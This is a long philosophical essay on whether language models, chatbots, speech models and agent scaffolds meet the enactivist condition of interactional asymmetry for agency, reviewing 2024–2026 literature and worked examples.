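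This reply is consistent with the 2009 paper, but it makes the verdict on asymmetry depend entirely on the verdict on individuality. If asymmetry makes no sense without an individual, the condition doesn't apply to language models, and it is wrong to say that they fail it "partially". Autoregression also couldn't increase the asymmetry on the model's side, because there would be no individual to which that side could belong. Barandiaran and Almendros can make their concession only if they accept some looser boundary that an observer draws.

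If we do draw a boundary, with the model and its context on one side and the users, files and websites on the other, premises 2 to 4 become factual claims that anyone can check, whatever they think of enactivism. An enactivist may still say that a positive result would show only that the system behaves as if it were the source. This is a real limitation, though perhaps a smaller one than it sounds, because an observer who can choose whether to group a desk with a lamp as one workplace still can't choose which computer sent an email.

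So only a fairly small part of the argument bears on asymmetry independently of the other conditions. This is mainly the claim that a model has no internal state, along with the weaker points about prompts and fixed paths.

### Automatic and autonomous

Having denied that models are agents, Barandiaran and Almendros ask what they are. They begin by distinguishing an operation from an action. An operation is a sequence of events that one can interpret as leading to some end state, and its definition comes from outside the mechanism that carries it out. An action gets its definition from the agent who performs it. A task is anything that one can describe as an operation when a machine does it and as an action when a human does it. For example, translating a letter is an operation for a program, an action for a translator and a task in either case. They extend this into a small vocabulary, with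 neutral words for people and machines in the middle:

| For a machine | For either | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Task | Action |
| Automaton | Performer | Agent |
| Automatic | Performant | Autonomous |
| End state | Goal | Purpose |

They place roles such as calculator, writer, painter and interlocutor in the middle column, which lets them say that ChatGPT writes or converses without implying that it intends to.

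An automatic system needs no human intervention to carry out its operations, while an autonomous system defines its own identity and norms. Barandiaran and Almendros call language models automata because they are automatic but not autonomous. An automaton can turn energy into operations unsupervised, even for months, but it has no identity or norms of its own. They draw this distinction using individuality and normativity, without reference to asymmetry, so a system could be an automaton by their definition and still meet the asymmetry condition.

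People can control a *linguistic* automaton, unlike a mechanical loom, by giving it a goal in ordinary language. The automaton can then check, at least in part, whether the result matches the wording of the goal. It can also issue such commands to itself and to other models. Barandiaran and Almendros consider this the capacity that really brings language models close to some aspects of human agency. Step 7 also relies on it, since a model that writes its own next instruction no longer gets all its instructions from a user.

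They attribute the models' apparent purpose to training. Training on texts in which people express purposes makes the output "purpose-structured". Later training, which rewards outputs that people approve of, makes it "purpose-bounded", so that it stays within limits people can interpret as following norms. On their account, neither makes the model purposeful, so a reply from ChatGPT may look like an attempt to help without anyone trying to help.

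In conversation, the user supplies part of what the model lacks. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an interlocutor automaton because it can take part in a conversation and because it mediates between people and an enormous body of written text. They also call it a "library-that-talks". Talking to ChatGPT is somewhat like imagining a conversation with an absent friend, except that the user receives actual replies. In their view, the experience is real, but the user is not talking to an agent.

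Barandiaran and Almendros also remark on asymmetry when they discuss writing, but they do not connect the remark with their verdict. When someone writes with pen and paper, almost all of the complexity in the interaction is on the writer's side. They say that autocomplete based on a language model challenges this imbalance between a complex person and a passive tool, because the program constantly reads what the person writes and proposes what might come next. This imbalance is one of complexity, whereas the 2009 condition is about modulation. Still, a program that keeps proposing the next words changes the course of the writing more than a notebook does, even if it only responds to what the person types.

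### Other enactivist arguments from 2024

Other enactivists besides Barandiaran and Almendros argued in 2024 that language models aren't agents, but not all of the arguments concern whether a model is the source of its interactions.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, regard language as something people do together, with tone, gesture, pauses and things left unsaid. They object to the idea that a language is a complete thing that developers can capture in data, because written text records only part of this activity. They identify embodiment, participation and precariousness as features of human language use that models lack, and conclude that current models cannot be linguistic agents in the way humans are.

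Precariousness means that a body's processes are always running down, and that the body has to act to continue. Acting relieves one tension and creates another. An animal that moves to find food, for example, uses energy and gets hungrier. This argument is mostly about individuality and norms, but it has some bearing on asymmetry because it explains why organisms keep initiating actions. An animal that did nothing until something prompted it would starve. A language model has no comparable need. But the 2009 condition only requires a system to modulate its interactions, for whatever reason, and the tremor meets it without relieving any need.

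Participation is more directly relevant, and it doesn't clearly count against models. Birhane and McGann say that people always speak in response to someone else, or in anticipation of a reply, as part of a shared activity such as a job interview. If so, human remarks are prompted too, and responding to a prompt can't be what disqualifies a chatbot. The difference they describe is in what happens after a remark, which settles one thing but leaves others unsettled and so keeps the conversation going. A person left with something unsettled may speak again, while a chatbot that has finished its answer does nothing more until the next message. A scaffold that runs the model again might reduce this difference in sustaining an interaction.

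Birhane and McGann also compare language models to aircraft. They say that an Airbus tells us little about how a hummingbird flies, and that a model's output is likewise a different phenomenon from human language. This is a good reply to the claim that engineers have reproduced human speech, but a weaker reply to the claim that models meet the asymmetry condition, because an Airbus does fly. If being the source of an interaction is like flying, a machine might do it by quite different means than an animal does.

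Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don’t know anything*, go further and say that language models "do not really do anything at all". They were replying to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who had suggested that models might build up knowledge of the world from their success at predicting text. They argue that a model is a tool, like a map, which does not know the way home, or an abacus, which is not good at arithmetic. On their view, models perform our tasks and have none of their own.

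Models would fail the asymmetry condition if they did nothing, but the reasons given for thinking they do nothing don't establish it. The fact that we set their tasks concerns norms, not whether they are a source of activity. A farmer sets a sheepdog's task, and breeders have shaped the dog for it over many generations, yet the dog is plainly a source of activity. (The dog also has needs of its own, but that too concerns norms.) The comparison with an abacus assumes that models do nothing, which is what it is supposed to show. The beads of an abacus move only when somebody moves them, so the user carries out every step of the calculation, whereas someone who asks a model to sort a mailbox doesn't carry out the steps in between.

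Goddu and colleagues' second argument is about knowledge. Someone who repeatedly sees a green light on a wall, then yellow, then red, could predict the next colour without knowing that there is a traffic light outside, or what would change the sequence. They infer that no amount of prediction from observations can yield an understanding of what it is to make something happen. This may be a good argument about a model that has only learned to continue text. It applies less clearly to models that developers also train on multi-step tasks, where the model's outputs affect what it receives next. Either way, the argument does not settle whether the model modulates anything, since a bacterium modulates its contact with sugar without understanding causes.

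### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT have agency but no intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros think the reverse, that language models are better understood as collective intelligence without agency. The disagreement is partly about words. Van Lier explains in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023) that Floridi relies on a very broad definition of an agent, which he and Jeff Sanders published in 2004. They define an agent as a system within an environment that "initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on it". They contrast it with a patient, which is, at least initially, acted on or responds. They accept that by this definition a person and an earthquake are both agents.

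Such a definition has some merit because it lets people discuss what software does to the world without first solving the philosophy of mind, and it allows for harm that no one intended. It is also fairly close to some enactivist writing. Floridi could accept the causal asymmetry that Barandiaran grants to a tornado and say that this is all he means by agency. The two sides would then disagree about whether agency also requires an individual with norms, but hardly at all about asymmetry in this weak sense.

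Under the 2004 definition, a chatbot is both an agent and a patient. It is an agent because it produces an effect on its user, and a patient because the user's message first acts on it and it responds. The definition avoids a contradiction only if one specifies which part of the exchange is meant. Floridi's category therefore helps less than it seems to in identifying which party is the source.

Van Lier objects that a word covering both people and earthquakes explains no more than "cause" or "force" would. She proposes that a model acts only as part of a collaborative agent, whose other part is human. She takes the idea from Sven Nyholm, who developed it for automated cars and weapons. ChatGPT produces no text without a prompt, and no useful text without a good prompt and some checking. Because the user supervises, the writing belongs to the user and ChatGPT together.

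This directly answers the question about asymmetry, because it attributes the activity to the user and the model together. It describes the chatbots of 2023 quite well, but it depends on supervision, which varies greatly between uses. A person who rewrites each prompt and corrects each paragraph is clearly directing the work, but this is less clear when the person is asleep while an agent answers the mail. A defender of the view could count the instructions that the owner wrote beforehand as supervision. But then a manager who leaves instructions with an employee is also supervising, and we don't usually conclude that the employee did nothing alone.

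Van Lier leaves open whether models might be agents in a stricter sense. She suggests that an agent is something that things can be "up to". Its behaviour follows stable patterns, but it can always depart from them. She sees how someone might apply this to a language model, with its probabilities as the pattern and its random draws as the departures. She asks whether a model can settle anything unprompted, and whether it can choose not to respond. The second question matters for asymmetry because the 2009 definition counts even the ability to halt a coupling. An ordinary chatbot has to produce something whenever a message arrives. The OpenClaw check comes closer to a choice, because the model can return a code word that stops any message from going out. The model still has to run and produce the code word, so whether this counts as not responding depends on where one draws the boundary.

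### A dissent within the embodied tradition

The most interesting opposition comes from *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, which shares most of the enactivists' starting points. It responds to the chapter on cognition in a 2024 book by Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who hold that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant in a situation. Sense-making is the enactivist term for having a perspective from which things matter. Embodied theories had long held that a system without sense-making could not use language competently, but language models now do. The paper argues that either models are sense-makers despite having no biological body, or competent language use does not require sense-making.

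Barandiaran and Almendros in effect choose the second option, since their linguistic automaton converses well but has no concern for anything. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* objects that this separates competence from lived experience, which undermines the claim that the two are intertwined in human beings. The paper therefore takes the first option and proposes that models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological embodiment.

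The objection has some force, particularly against anyone who once predicted that machines without bodies would never manage common sense. But the second option is less damaging than the paper suggests. A machine that produces competent language without lived experience doesn't show that people do the same. Human competence could depend on experience throughout, while a machine trained on what people wrote reaches something similar without it. Barandiaran and Almendros could give roughly this answer, since they trace the purposes that appear in a model's output to the people who wrote the training texts.

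The dispute affects asymmetry only through premise 5. If models are sense-makers, they have some norms of their own, and the part of the case that rests on missing norms fails even on the strict reading. A model could still make sense of what people send it without ever changing the terms of its interaction with them, just as the kitten has norms of its own even though its mother moves it.

### How the verdict stands in 2026

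The paragraph on asymmetry in *Transforming Agency* is almost word for word the same in the March 2026 text as in the July 2024 text, including the concession about autoregression. Barandiaran and Almendros did add a remark on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They say that training a model to do this gives it capacities to carry out procedures, but that these capacities are still only purpose-structured and purpose-bounded.

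Their closing paragraph is firmer than what comes before it. They write that language models fall "decisively short" of the criteria, and they list the models' "fundamentally reactive nature" among the limitations that preclude genuine agency. They no longer use the word "partially". This is a little odd, because their step 7 implies that the answer should change as engineers build more around the models. The agents they had in mind in 2024 were projects such as AutoGPT, which appeared in the spring of 2023, and scaffolds have developed a good deal since. They could reasonably reply that the other two conditions still rule out agency, but in that case reactivity is not what precludes it.

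In a more specific footnote, they write that a model that can process pictures still has no body in the enactivist sense, because it analyses a static image and does not explore its surroundings. They say it lacks the loop found in an agent, where actions bring about new sensations that shape the next action. That is a fair description of a chatbot with an uploaded photograph. An agent scaffold has a loop that at least resembles what they say is missing, because each tool result can affect the next call, but this loop contains nothing like the value that an organism's surroundings have for the organism.

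Later work tends to repeat the verdict without the argument about asymmetry. In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) name all three conditions and report that current systems do not meet them. Their reasons are that models depend on people for their existence and maintenance and have no norms of their own, which are grounds for failing the individuality and normativity conditions. The paper does not mention that earlier work found models to fail the asymmetry condition only in part.

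Cuffari and colleagues use this verdict to describe what happens when people talk to chatbots. When two people converse, each has norms of their own, and the conversation also develops a dynamic that neither controls. Enactivists call this participatory sense-making. It requires two autonomous participants, so a person and a chatbot cannot do it. Cuffari and colleagues propose the term "susceptive sense-making" for what happens instead, in which the person alone takes up and sustains the meaning. Part of their evidence is a 2026 study by Rasenberg, Fischer and Dingemanse of real conversations with early versions of ChatGPT. Users would open with a warning such as "this is not a task", meaning that more was to come, and ChatGPT would immediately produce a long, useless answer. Users called this "rushing" and made an effort to prevent it.

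This fits the picture of a reactive system, since a person would have waited. But the behavior is partly due to the chat program, which runs the model whenever a message arrives, and the observation doesn't show that the same model would behave this way in every scaffold. Cuffari and colleagues also write that users undergo "modulations to their own autonomy", and they attribute the modulating to a designed system rather than a living sense-maker. This counts against the picture of a reactive system, although they mean it as a puzzle for their theory, and the user's autonomy isn't quite the same as the conditions of the coupling.

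*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) also describes an asymmetry between people and language models, but it concerns norms and responsibility, not which side drives the interaction. Fenoglio argues that only people enforce the norms of correctness in an exchange with a model, that only they are accountable, and that an output has whatever standing they give it. He adds that no behaviour, however capable the model, could count as evidence against his view, because standing in a practice is a position that others confer and not an ability. That may be defensible for responsibility, but the interactional asymmetry of 2009 is a different sort of claim, because one can find out whether a system changes the terms of its interactions by looking at how it runs.

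Cuffari and colleagues do make one checkable statement of this kind, which is that conversations with language models did not, at the time of writing, take place without human engagement and prompting. Earlier in the paper, they mention OpenClaw as one of the tools people hand their tasks to. If an OpenClaw installation goes through its owner's mail overnight on a timer installed weeks earlier, it fits the statement only if installing the timer counts as prompting.

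## Whether a model answering a prompt is merely reactive

Calling a system "reactive" can mean that something outside it starts its activity, that its current input alone fixes its output, or that it cannot change its later input. An outdoor thermometer is reactive in all three senses. A chess program waits for the opponent's move and may always give the same answer to the same position, but it isn't reactive in the third sense, because its moves change what the opponent plays next. Interactional asymmetry depends much more on this ability to change later input than on what starts the activity, since an outside trigger for migration doesn't disqualify a bird.

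Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT reactive without separating these meanings. Which meanings apply depends on how a model produces a reply and on whether one considers a single token or the whole reply.

### One reply, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What is the capital of Georgia?" This message is the trigger. The chat program adds it to the context, after the developer's instructions, and runs the model.

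The model processes the whole context in one pass. In the kind of network that chatbots use, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of what such networks can compute. Adding a token at the end therefore doesn't change the results already computed for earlier tokens. The program can keep those results in a cache and compute only what the new token requires.

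Autoregression then carries on without the user until the program draws the stop token, which marks the end of the reply. The model gives the stop token some probability at every step, so the model's output also determines how long the reply is, up to the operator's limit. If x is the context at the start and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

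Every factor after the first depends on tokens that the model itself has produced.

| Meaning of "reactive" | One next-token computation | A whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Something outside starts it | True: the program runs the model | True of the start; after that, the loop runs until the stop token or the limit |
| The current input alone fixes the output | True of the probabilities, but not of the token if the program draws at random | True of the probabilities of whole replies, but each token also depends on the earlier draws |
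| It cannot change later input | True while it runs, though its token becomes part of the next input | False |

Barandiaran and Almendros describe a single computation quite well when they write of an "instantaneously reactive path" to the next output, but a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred such computations. The user's message does fix the probability of every possible reply, so nothing new enters after the start. But this means only that the rest of the reply unfolds without outside help, which is hardly a reason to call the process passive.

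### What "no internal state" could mean

At least three things might count as a model's state, the S on which modulation depends in equation 3 of the 2009 definition.

The weights are inside the model, but they stay the same throughout a conversation, so they cannot explain why the model asks a question at one moment and gives an answer at another. They therefore fit better into the rule H than into S.

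The cached results change with every token and are stored in the memory of the machine that runs the model, so the claim that there is no internal state is, taken literally, false in the middle of a reply. Barandiaran and Almendros mention in a footnote that the program doesn't reprocess the whole input at each step, but they treat this as a matter of computational efficiency. They could add that the cache doesn't matter for their argument, because a program that lost it could rebuild it from the text and the weights and would get the same probabilities, apart from rounding errors. A model that loses both the text and the cache has nothing left of the conversation, whereas a person who loses their notes of one still remembers some of it.

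Barandiaran and Almendros suggest testing a chatbot by asking it to think of a number, keep it secret and do sums with it. If the model writes only "I have one", the transcript doesn't determine the number, and rerunning the chat from that point can produce a different number each time. But a reasoning model can write the number in a passage that the user doesn't see, and the number stays the same as long as the program keeps that passage in the context. For practical purposes, the model then has a private state made of text.

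It is harder to say whether this text is *internal*. Barandiaran and Almendros speak of "externalized" feedback, and users and developers do write much of the context, which a program can also shorten or edit. But nobody else normally writes in the context while the model is replying, and the unfinished reply serves mainly to determine what comes next. It seems more sensible here to count the model and its context as one system, because without the context nothing carries the interaction from one token to the next. Enactivists will reply, fairly, that an observer has drawn this boundary, but the same is true of a boundary around the network alone.

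Even if all the text counts as part of the environment, the network has a state during each pass, namely the activations in its layers. Equation 3 sets no minimum for the interval T, so a fraction of a second is enough. But this state would depend entirely on the text the network has just read, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on the temperature, so the objection that models have no state of their own still largely holds.

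### What writing adds to computing power

Computer science gives a separate reason to treat the text as state. A single pass goes through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Theorists therefore compare it to a circuit of fixed depth. One class of problems that such circuits can solve is TC⁰, where the circuits use the ordinary logical operations and a gate that reports what the majority of its inputs say. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers, the type of network behind language models, stay within TC⁰ if they have to answer at once. (This assumes that the precision of their numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.)

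Given five cups on a table and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, the task is to work out where each cup ends up. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) discuss the mathematical version of this task, which most theorists believe lies outside TC⁰. They prove that a transformer can do it if it may write a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the input. Intuitively, it can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, and then it needs only the latest order and the next instruction to work out the next order.

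The computational power a transformer gains depends on how many steps it may write. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length, the transformer remains within TC⁰. With a polynomial number of steps, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With unlimited steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A 2026 proof establishes this last result for the type of attention that real models use.

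In the proofs, the generated tokens and the original input together serve as a Turing machine's tape. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length, which a network of fixed size cannot store, so the transformer writes a record of each step instead. To read the current symbol, it adds up the machine's past movements to find its position on the tape, looks for the last time the machine was there, and takes the symbol the machine wrote then.

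Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, although almost everyone in the field expects it to be. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, also note that such results concern what a suitable transformer could compute, not whether training would produce it.

These results count against seeing a reply as one long reflex, because a system that writes as it goes can do things that a single pass probably cannot. But they don't concern the system's interaction with an environment. A Turing machine could work on one problem for a year without affecting anything around it, so this kind of computing power is not interactional asymmetry.

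### A question back to the user

Georgia is both a country and an American state, so the chatbot might either answer or ask which one the user means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers "Atlanta" with probability 0.7 and asks "The state or the country?" with probability 0.3. After the answer, the chance that the user's next message specifies which Georgia is 0.1, because most users just say thank you or leave. After the question, it is 0.9. The overall chance is

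0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

If an earlier remark about travel in the Caucasus raises the probability that the model asks which Georgia the user means to 0.8, but doesn't change how users respond, the chance that the next message specifies which Georgia becomes 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. Here 0.1 is the chance that the user specifies it when the model doesn't ask, and 0.9 is the chance when it does. The model's output therefore affects what the user sends next, so a chatbot is not reactive in the sense of being unable to change its later input.

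So far this is only coupling, like that of the fixed-gain heater. Modulation requires a change in the terms of the exchange, such as the effect a given word has on the model's reply. If a user opens a conversation with "country", the chance that the model replies "Tbilisi" might be 0.001. If the user sends the same word after the model's question, the chance might be 0.98. The word's effect has changed because of something the model wrote, as a cold day's effect on a room changes once the heater has raised its gain.

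In the 2009 equations, S would be the state of the model and its context, and E would be the state of the user. The condition p would be which question, if any, is open between them. The rest of Q would include the English language, the chat program and the user's patience. Writing the question changes p, and T is the few seconds this takes.

Someone could dispute this in three ways. First, the open question is partly text in the context, so one can treat it as part of S and describe the whole conversation with a single longer rule, the same problem that arose with the heater's gain. Second, someone who assigns the transcript to the environment will say that the model has changed only E. Third, the open question is partly in the user's head, where it has an effect only if the user cooperates, and a user who ignores it and asks about the weather has changed p back.

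The user also modulates the conversation at least as much as the model does. The user raised the topic of Georgia and so set the terms for the model's reply. The 2009 definition requires that the environment, which here is the user, "typically" does not do this. In an ordinary chat the user does it all the time, though the same is true of any conversation between two people. The example supports the claim that a model can modulate a conversation, but not the claim that it is the conversation's main source.

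### Rules and random draws

Barandiaran and Almendros compare drawing a token to spinning a roulette wheel on which each token's segment is proportional to its probability. The network determines the segment sizes, and a random number generator in the surrounding program provides the spin. So if the model asks about Georgia when that question had a probability of 0.3, one might attribute the choice to the generator.

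The program doesn't have to choose tokens at random. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the network's calculation is deterministic, and that the output is too if the program always takes the most probable token or fixes the random number generator's starting number in advance. With a fixed starting number, the chatbot would ask just as many clarifying questions, and no user could notice the difference. It would be strange if the source of the interaction depended on whether that number was fixed.

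Randomness neither makes something a source of activity nor prevents it from being one. A Parkinson's tremor is arbitrary from the patient's point of view and still passes the asymmetry condition. Determinism is no obstacle either, because equation 3 is itself a rule. The change has to depend on the system's state, which we can test by comparing contexts. A weighted coin could also produce a request for clarification 30% of the time, but it would do so just as often when the user asks for the capital of France, where the model might ask once in a thousand conversations. The network contributes this difference, regardless of where the random numbers come from.

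### Models that set the length of their own reasoning

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps until it produces a token that closes the reasoning. Operators can usually choose a level of effort or cap the length, but within those limits the length depends on the model's output. If the chance of closing after each step were one half, the model would write two steps on average, and at one in fifty it would write fifty. In practice the chance varies from step to step. For example, a step that reveals a mistake tends to make further steps more likely.

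Most of the theoretical results assume that somebody fixes the number of steps in advance. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that simulating an arbitrary Turing machine instead requires the computation to continue until a special token appears. No general method can determine beforehand how long an arbitrary Turing machine will run, so an outside party could not always set the right length, even in principle.

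A reasoning model's reply is less dependent on its trigger, because the same short message can lead to two seconds of reasoning or twenty minutes. But this adds little to interactional asymmetry. While the model is only reasoning, it makes the user wait, but it receives nothing from them and sends them nothing they can act on. It is regulating its own computation, and the exchange then resumes much as before.

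### Models that can end a conversation

Halting a coupling is enough to meet the 2009 definition, but a stop token doesn't halt one. It only ends a reply, and the user can still send another message, which will affect the model as usual.

Since August 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have been able to end conversations in Anthropic's consumer chat products (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Anthropic intended this for extreme cases of persistent abuse, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, and for users who ask Claude to end a chat. It instructed Claude not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The company developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could.

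The feature remains in use in late 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reports that ending the conversation is still the company's primary response to such behaviour, both on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its programming tool. Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. The response therefore depends largely on the model's output in the conversation. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that Anthropic had published no figures by October, so it is unclear how often the model ends conversations.

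Ending a conversation fits equation 3 better than asking a question does. Once the model closes the chat, the user can no longer send a message in that conversation and get a reply. The model has changed a condition of the exchange without relying on the user's cooperation. The change also depends on what has happened in the conversation, which is part of S if S includes the context.

But the model halts only one thread. The user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The user is then still coupled to the same model, so one could say that Claude has closed off only one of many ways for the user to interact with it. When the user has asked Claude to end the chat, the user looks more like the source of the change than the model does.

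The ability also depends on the software around the model. *Section 5*, a summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model consistently raised several concerns in interviews, including the lack of a tool for ending conversations in Claude Code. By November 2026 the company was relying on such a tool there. If the same model can end a conversation in one program but not in another, the question of asymmetry makes sense only for a model in a particular program. The diver's ability to dive likewise depends on being at the edge of a cliff, though in the model's case Anthropic supplied the tool and can remove it.

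### Speech models that listen while they talk

In the cases discussed so far, each reply has needed a message to start it. But "full-duplex" speech models process the user's voice while they are talking, and can talk while the user is still speaking. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey from November, describes behaviors for these models such as continuing, stopping, giving way, resuming and making small sounds of attention like "mm-hm".

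According to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026), some systems have a dedicated mechanism that determines when to start or stop speaking, while in others the process that generates the words also determines the timing. Covo-Audio is of the second kind. During the user's turn, it produces a continuous series of tokens that mean "keep listening", and then a token that switches it to speaking (*Covo-Audio Technical Report*, 2026). *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) describes a model that also receives its own speech as input while the loudspeaker plays it, and uses this input when producing a token that controls its speaking.

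The difference matters for the stricter version of asymmetry, which doesn't allow an isolated module to drive the system. A separate detector that starts the model's speech after a fixed pause resembles the circuit on the wall that turns up the heater. A model whose timing depends on everything said so far is a better candidate for meeting the stricter condition.

A full-duplex speech model keeps computing while it is silent, unlike a text chatbot between messages. In *D2*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted ordinary speech models into full-duplex ones that update every 80 milliseconds and can output either speech or silence at each update. A clock triggers each run of the model, rather than the user's turn. The best of these models took its turn successfully in 99.2% of test cases, with a delay of about half a second, and handled interruptions in 99.5%. These results are impressive,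 but the tests mainly reward a model for fitting in with the user.

In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) tested what makes such models speak. They wrote forty monologues on everyday topics and had synthetic voices read them. Versions on the same topic differed in only one place, where the speaker asked the model a question, made a false claim, announced something dangerous, fell silent for a second and a half, or said something neutral. In most versions, they shortened the gaps between words so a pause could not serve as the cue. They counted how often a model began to say at least four words within the next four seconds.

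| Model | Neutral remark | Direct question | False claim | Danger | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 7% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| PersonaPlex | 10% | 34% | 7% | 16% | 83% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 42% | 35% | 41% | 42% | 68% |

Direct questions and silences had much more effect than false claims or dangers. Telling Moshi and PersonaPlex at the start to interrupt if the speaker said anything wrong made almost no difference. Peng and colleagues also measured the two models' internal probability of producing a word, to check whether a false claim made them more likely to speak even when they stayed silent. That probability was slightly lower after a false claim than after a neutral remark. When the speaker paused for ten seconds to leave room for a reply, the two models challenged only 14% and 15% of the false claims they replied to, and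 warned of the danger in only 4% and 7% of their replies to dangerous plans.

These models can speak at any moment, but in practice most of them wait until someone addresses them or stops talking. This supports Barandiaran and Almendros to some extent, since removing the fixed turns did not make the models much less reactive. The evidence is not decisive, because the models might do better with other training, and Peng and colleagues didn't test the large commercial voice assistants. Much of the failure is also a failure to follow norms, such as correcting a mistake, and a listener who never does that may still steer a conversation.

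Unusually, Raon-SpeechChat talked a great deal whatever the speaker said, and it began many of its utterances before the critical remark was over. This is poor conversation, but it resembles the tremor, which meets the asymmetry condition.

However, the experiment cannot show whether any of these models modulates a conversation, because the monologues were recordings that the model could not affect. A model that interrupts a live speaker might make the speaker pause, repeat something or give up the turn, and the asymmetry condition is about those effects.

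## What an agent scaffold adds, and who controls each step

A chatbot's words can change what its user sends next, but the exchange ends when the user stops replying. An agent scaffold makes the model depend less on the user by returning the result of each step to the model, so a single request can lead to hours of activity. This is roughly why Barandiaran and Almendros conceded that scaffolds increase the asymmetry on the model's side. The size of the increase depends on how much of the activity is determined by the model's output rather than by the surrounding software.

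### Repairing a failing test

Anthropic's developer documentation illustrates the agent loop with an example in which a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a program's login code. Three of the program's tests are failing. A test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and checks whether the result is right.

| Step | What happens | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request arrives | User |
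| 2 | The scaffold puts together the context, including a list of the available tools | Scaffold |
| 3 | The model outputs a command that runs the tests | Model |
| 4 | The scaffold runs the command, if the permissions allow it | Scaffold, under settings that people chose |
| 5 | Three tests fail | Environment |
| 6 | The model outputs calls to read the login code and its tests, and the scaffold adds both files to the context | Model for the choice of files, environment for their contents |
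| 7 | The model outputs a correction to the code and a second command to run the tests | Model |
| 8 | All three tests pass | Environment, in the state the correction left it in |
| 9 | The model outputs a closing message without a tool call | Model |
| 10 | The loop ends | Scaffold, by a fixed rule |

The model runs four times in this example. GitHub, whose coding agent works in much the same way, explains that each turn is one call to the model and that the model receives the full history every time. The scaffold starts all four runs, the first in response to the user and the other three because a tool the model had called returned a result. The model's earlier output is therefore part of what triggers each run after the first.

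The calls to read files are a good candidate for modulation. Suppose a colleague rewrote a comment in the login code that morning. The new comment cannot affect what the model writes next while the model has only the test results, but it can once the file is in the context. The model's output has changed which parts of the environment can affect the model, and that is a condition of the coupling, the p in equation 3 of the 2009 definition. The correction to the code is a less clear example because it mainly changes the state of the environment, and a large effect on the environment is not enough to meet the asymmetry condition.

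An ordinary script could also run the tests and then print the file that failed, and Equation 3, read literally, would cover it too. But the script follows a rule that was written for this one purpose, whereas the model's next call depends on the whole context, which might include a remark by the user that the bug first appeared on Tuesday. This difference matters for the stricter version of the condition, which excludes changes that come from an isolated part of the system.

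Either the model or the scaffold can end the loop. The model's closing message may also be a question to the user, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes about Codex. In that case the task is unfinished and the user has to act next. The scaffold can end the loop early if a developer has capped the number of turns or the money spent. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped Claude after it read the code but before it corrected anything.

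### Five extensions

Barandiaran and Almendros list five ways in which engineers turn chatbots into agent-like systems: extended memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction among several agents. Most products combine them, but the five contribute differently to starting, sustaining and modulating an interaction.

A scaffold extends a model's memory by storing text outside the context and bringing parts of it back later. For example, it may replace a long conversation with a summary the model has written. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes long-term stores that also hold records of past attempts and libraries of reusable skills. Memory mainly sustains an interaction by letting a task continue after the context has filled up. It can also modulate an interaction. If the model has noted that its owner hates phone calls, it will respond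 to the instruction "get hold of the dentist" by sending an email, whereas before it might have called.

Planning means splitting a task into smaller ones. The simplest method is to prompt the model to write a plan before it begins. In more elaborate methods, the model writes several plans as branches of a tree and assesses each one. A written plan helps to sustain the loop, because every unfinished item gives the model something to do without a new message from the user. But the plan doesn't modulate the interaction with the environment until the model acts on it.

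In self-evaluation, the scaffold or a second model prompts the model to look for and correct mistakes in its earlier output. In Claude Code, a user can set a goal, such as a certain score on a website speed test. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) explains that a separate evaluator model then checks the goal each time Claude tries to stop, and sends it back to work until it reaches the goal or a maximum number of turns. The work therefore continues after the main model would have stopped. Whether this counts as persistence or as a push from outside depends on whether we count the evaluator as part of the system.

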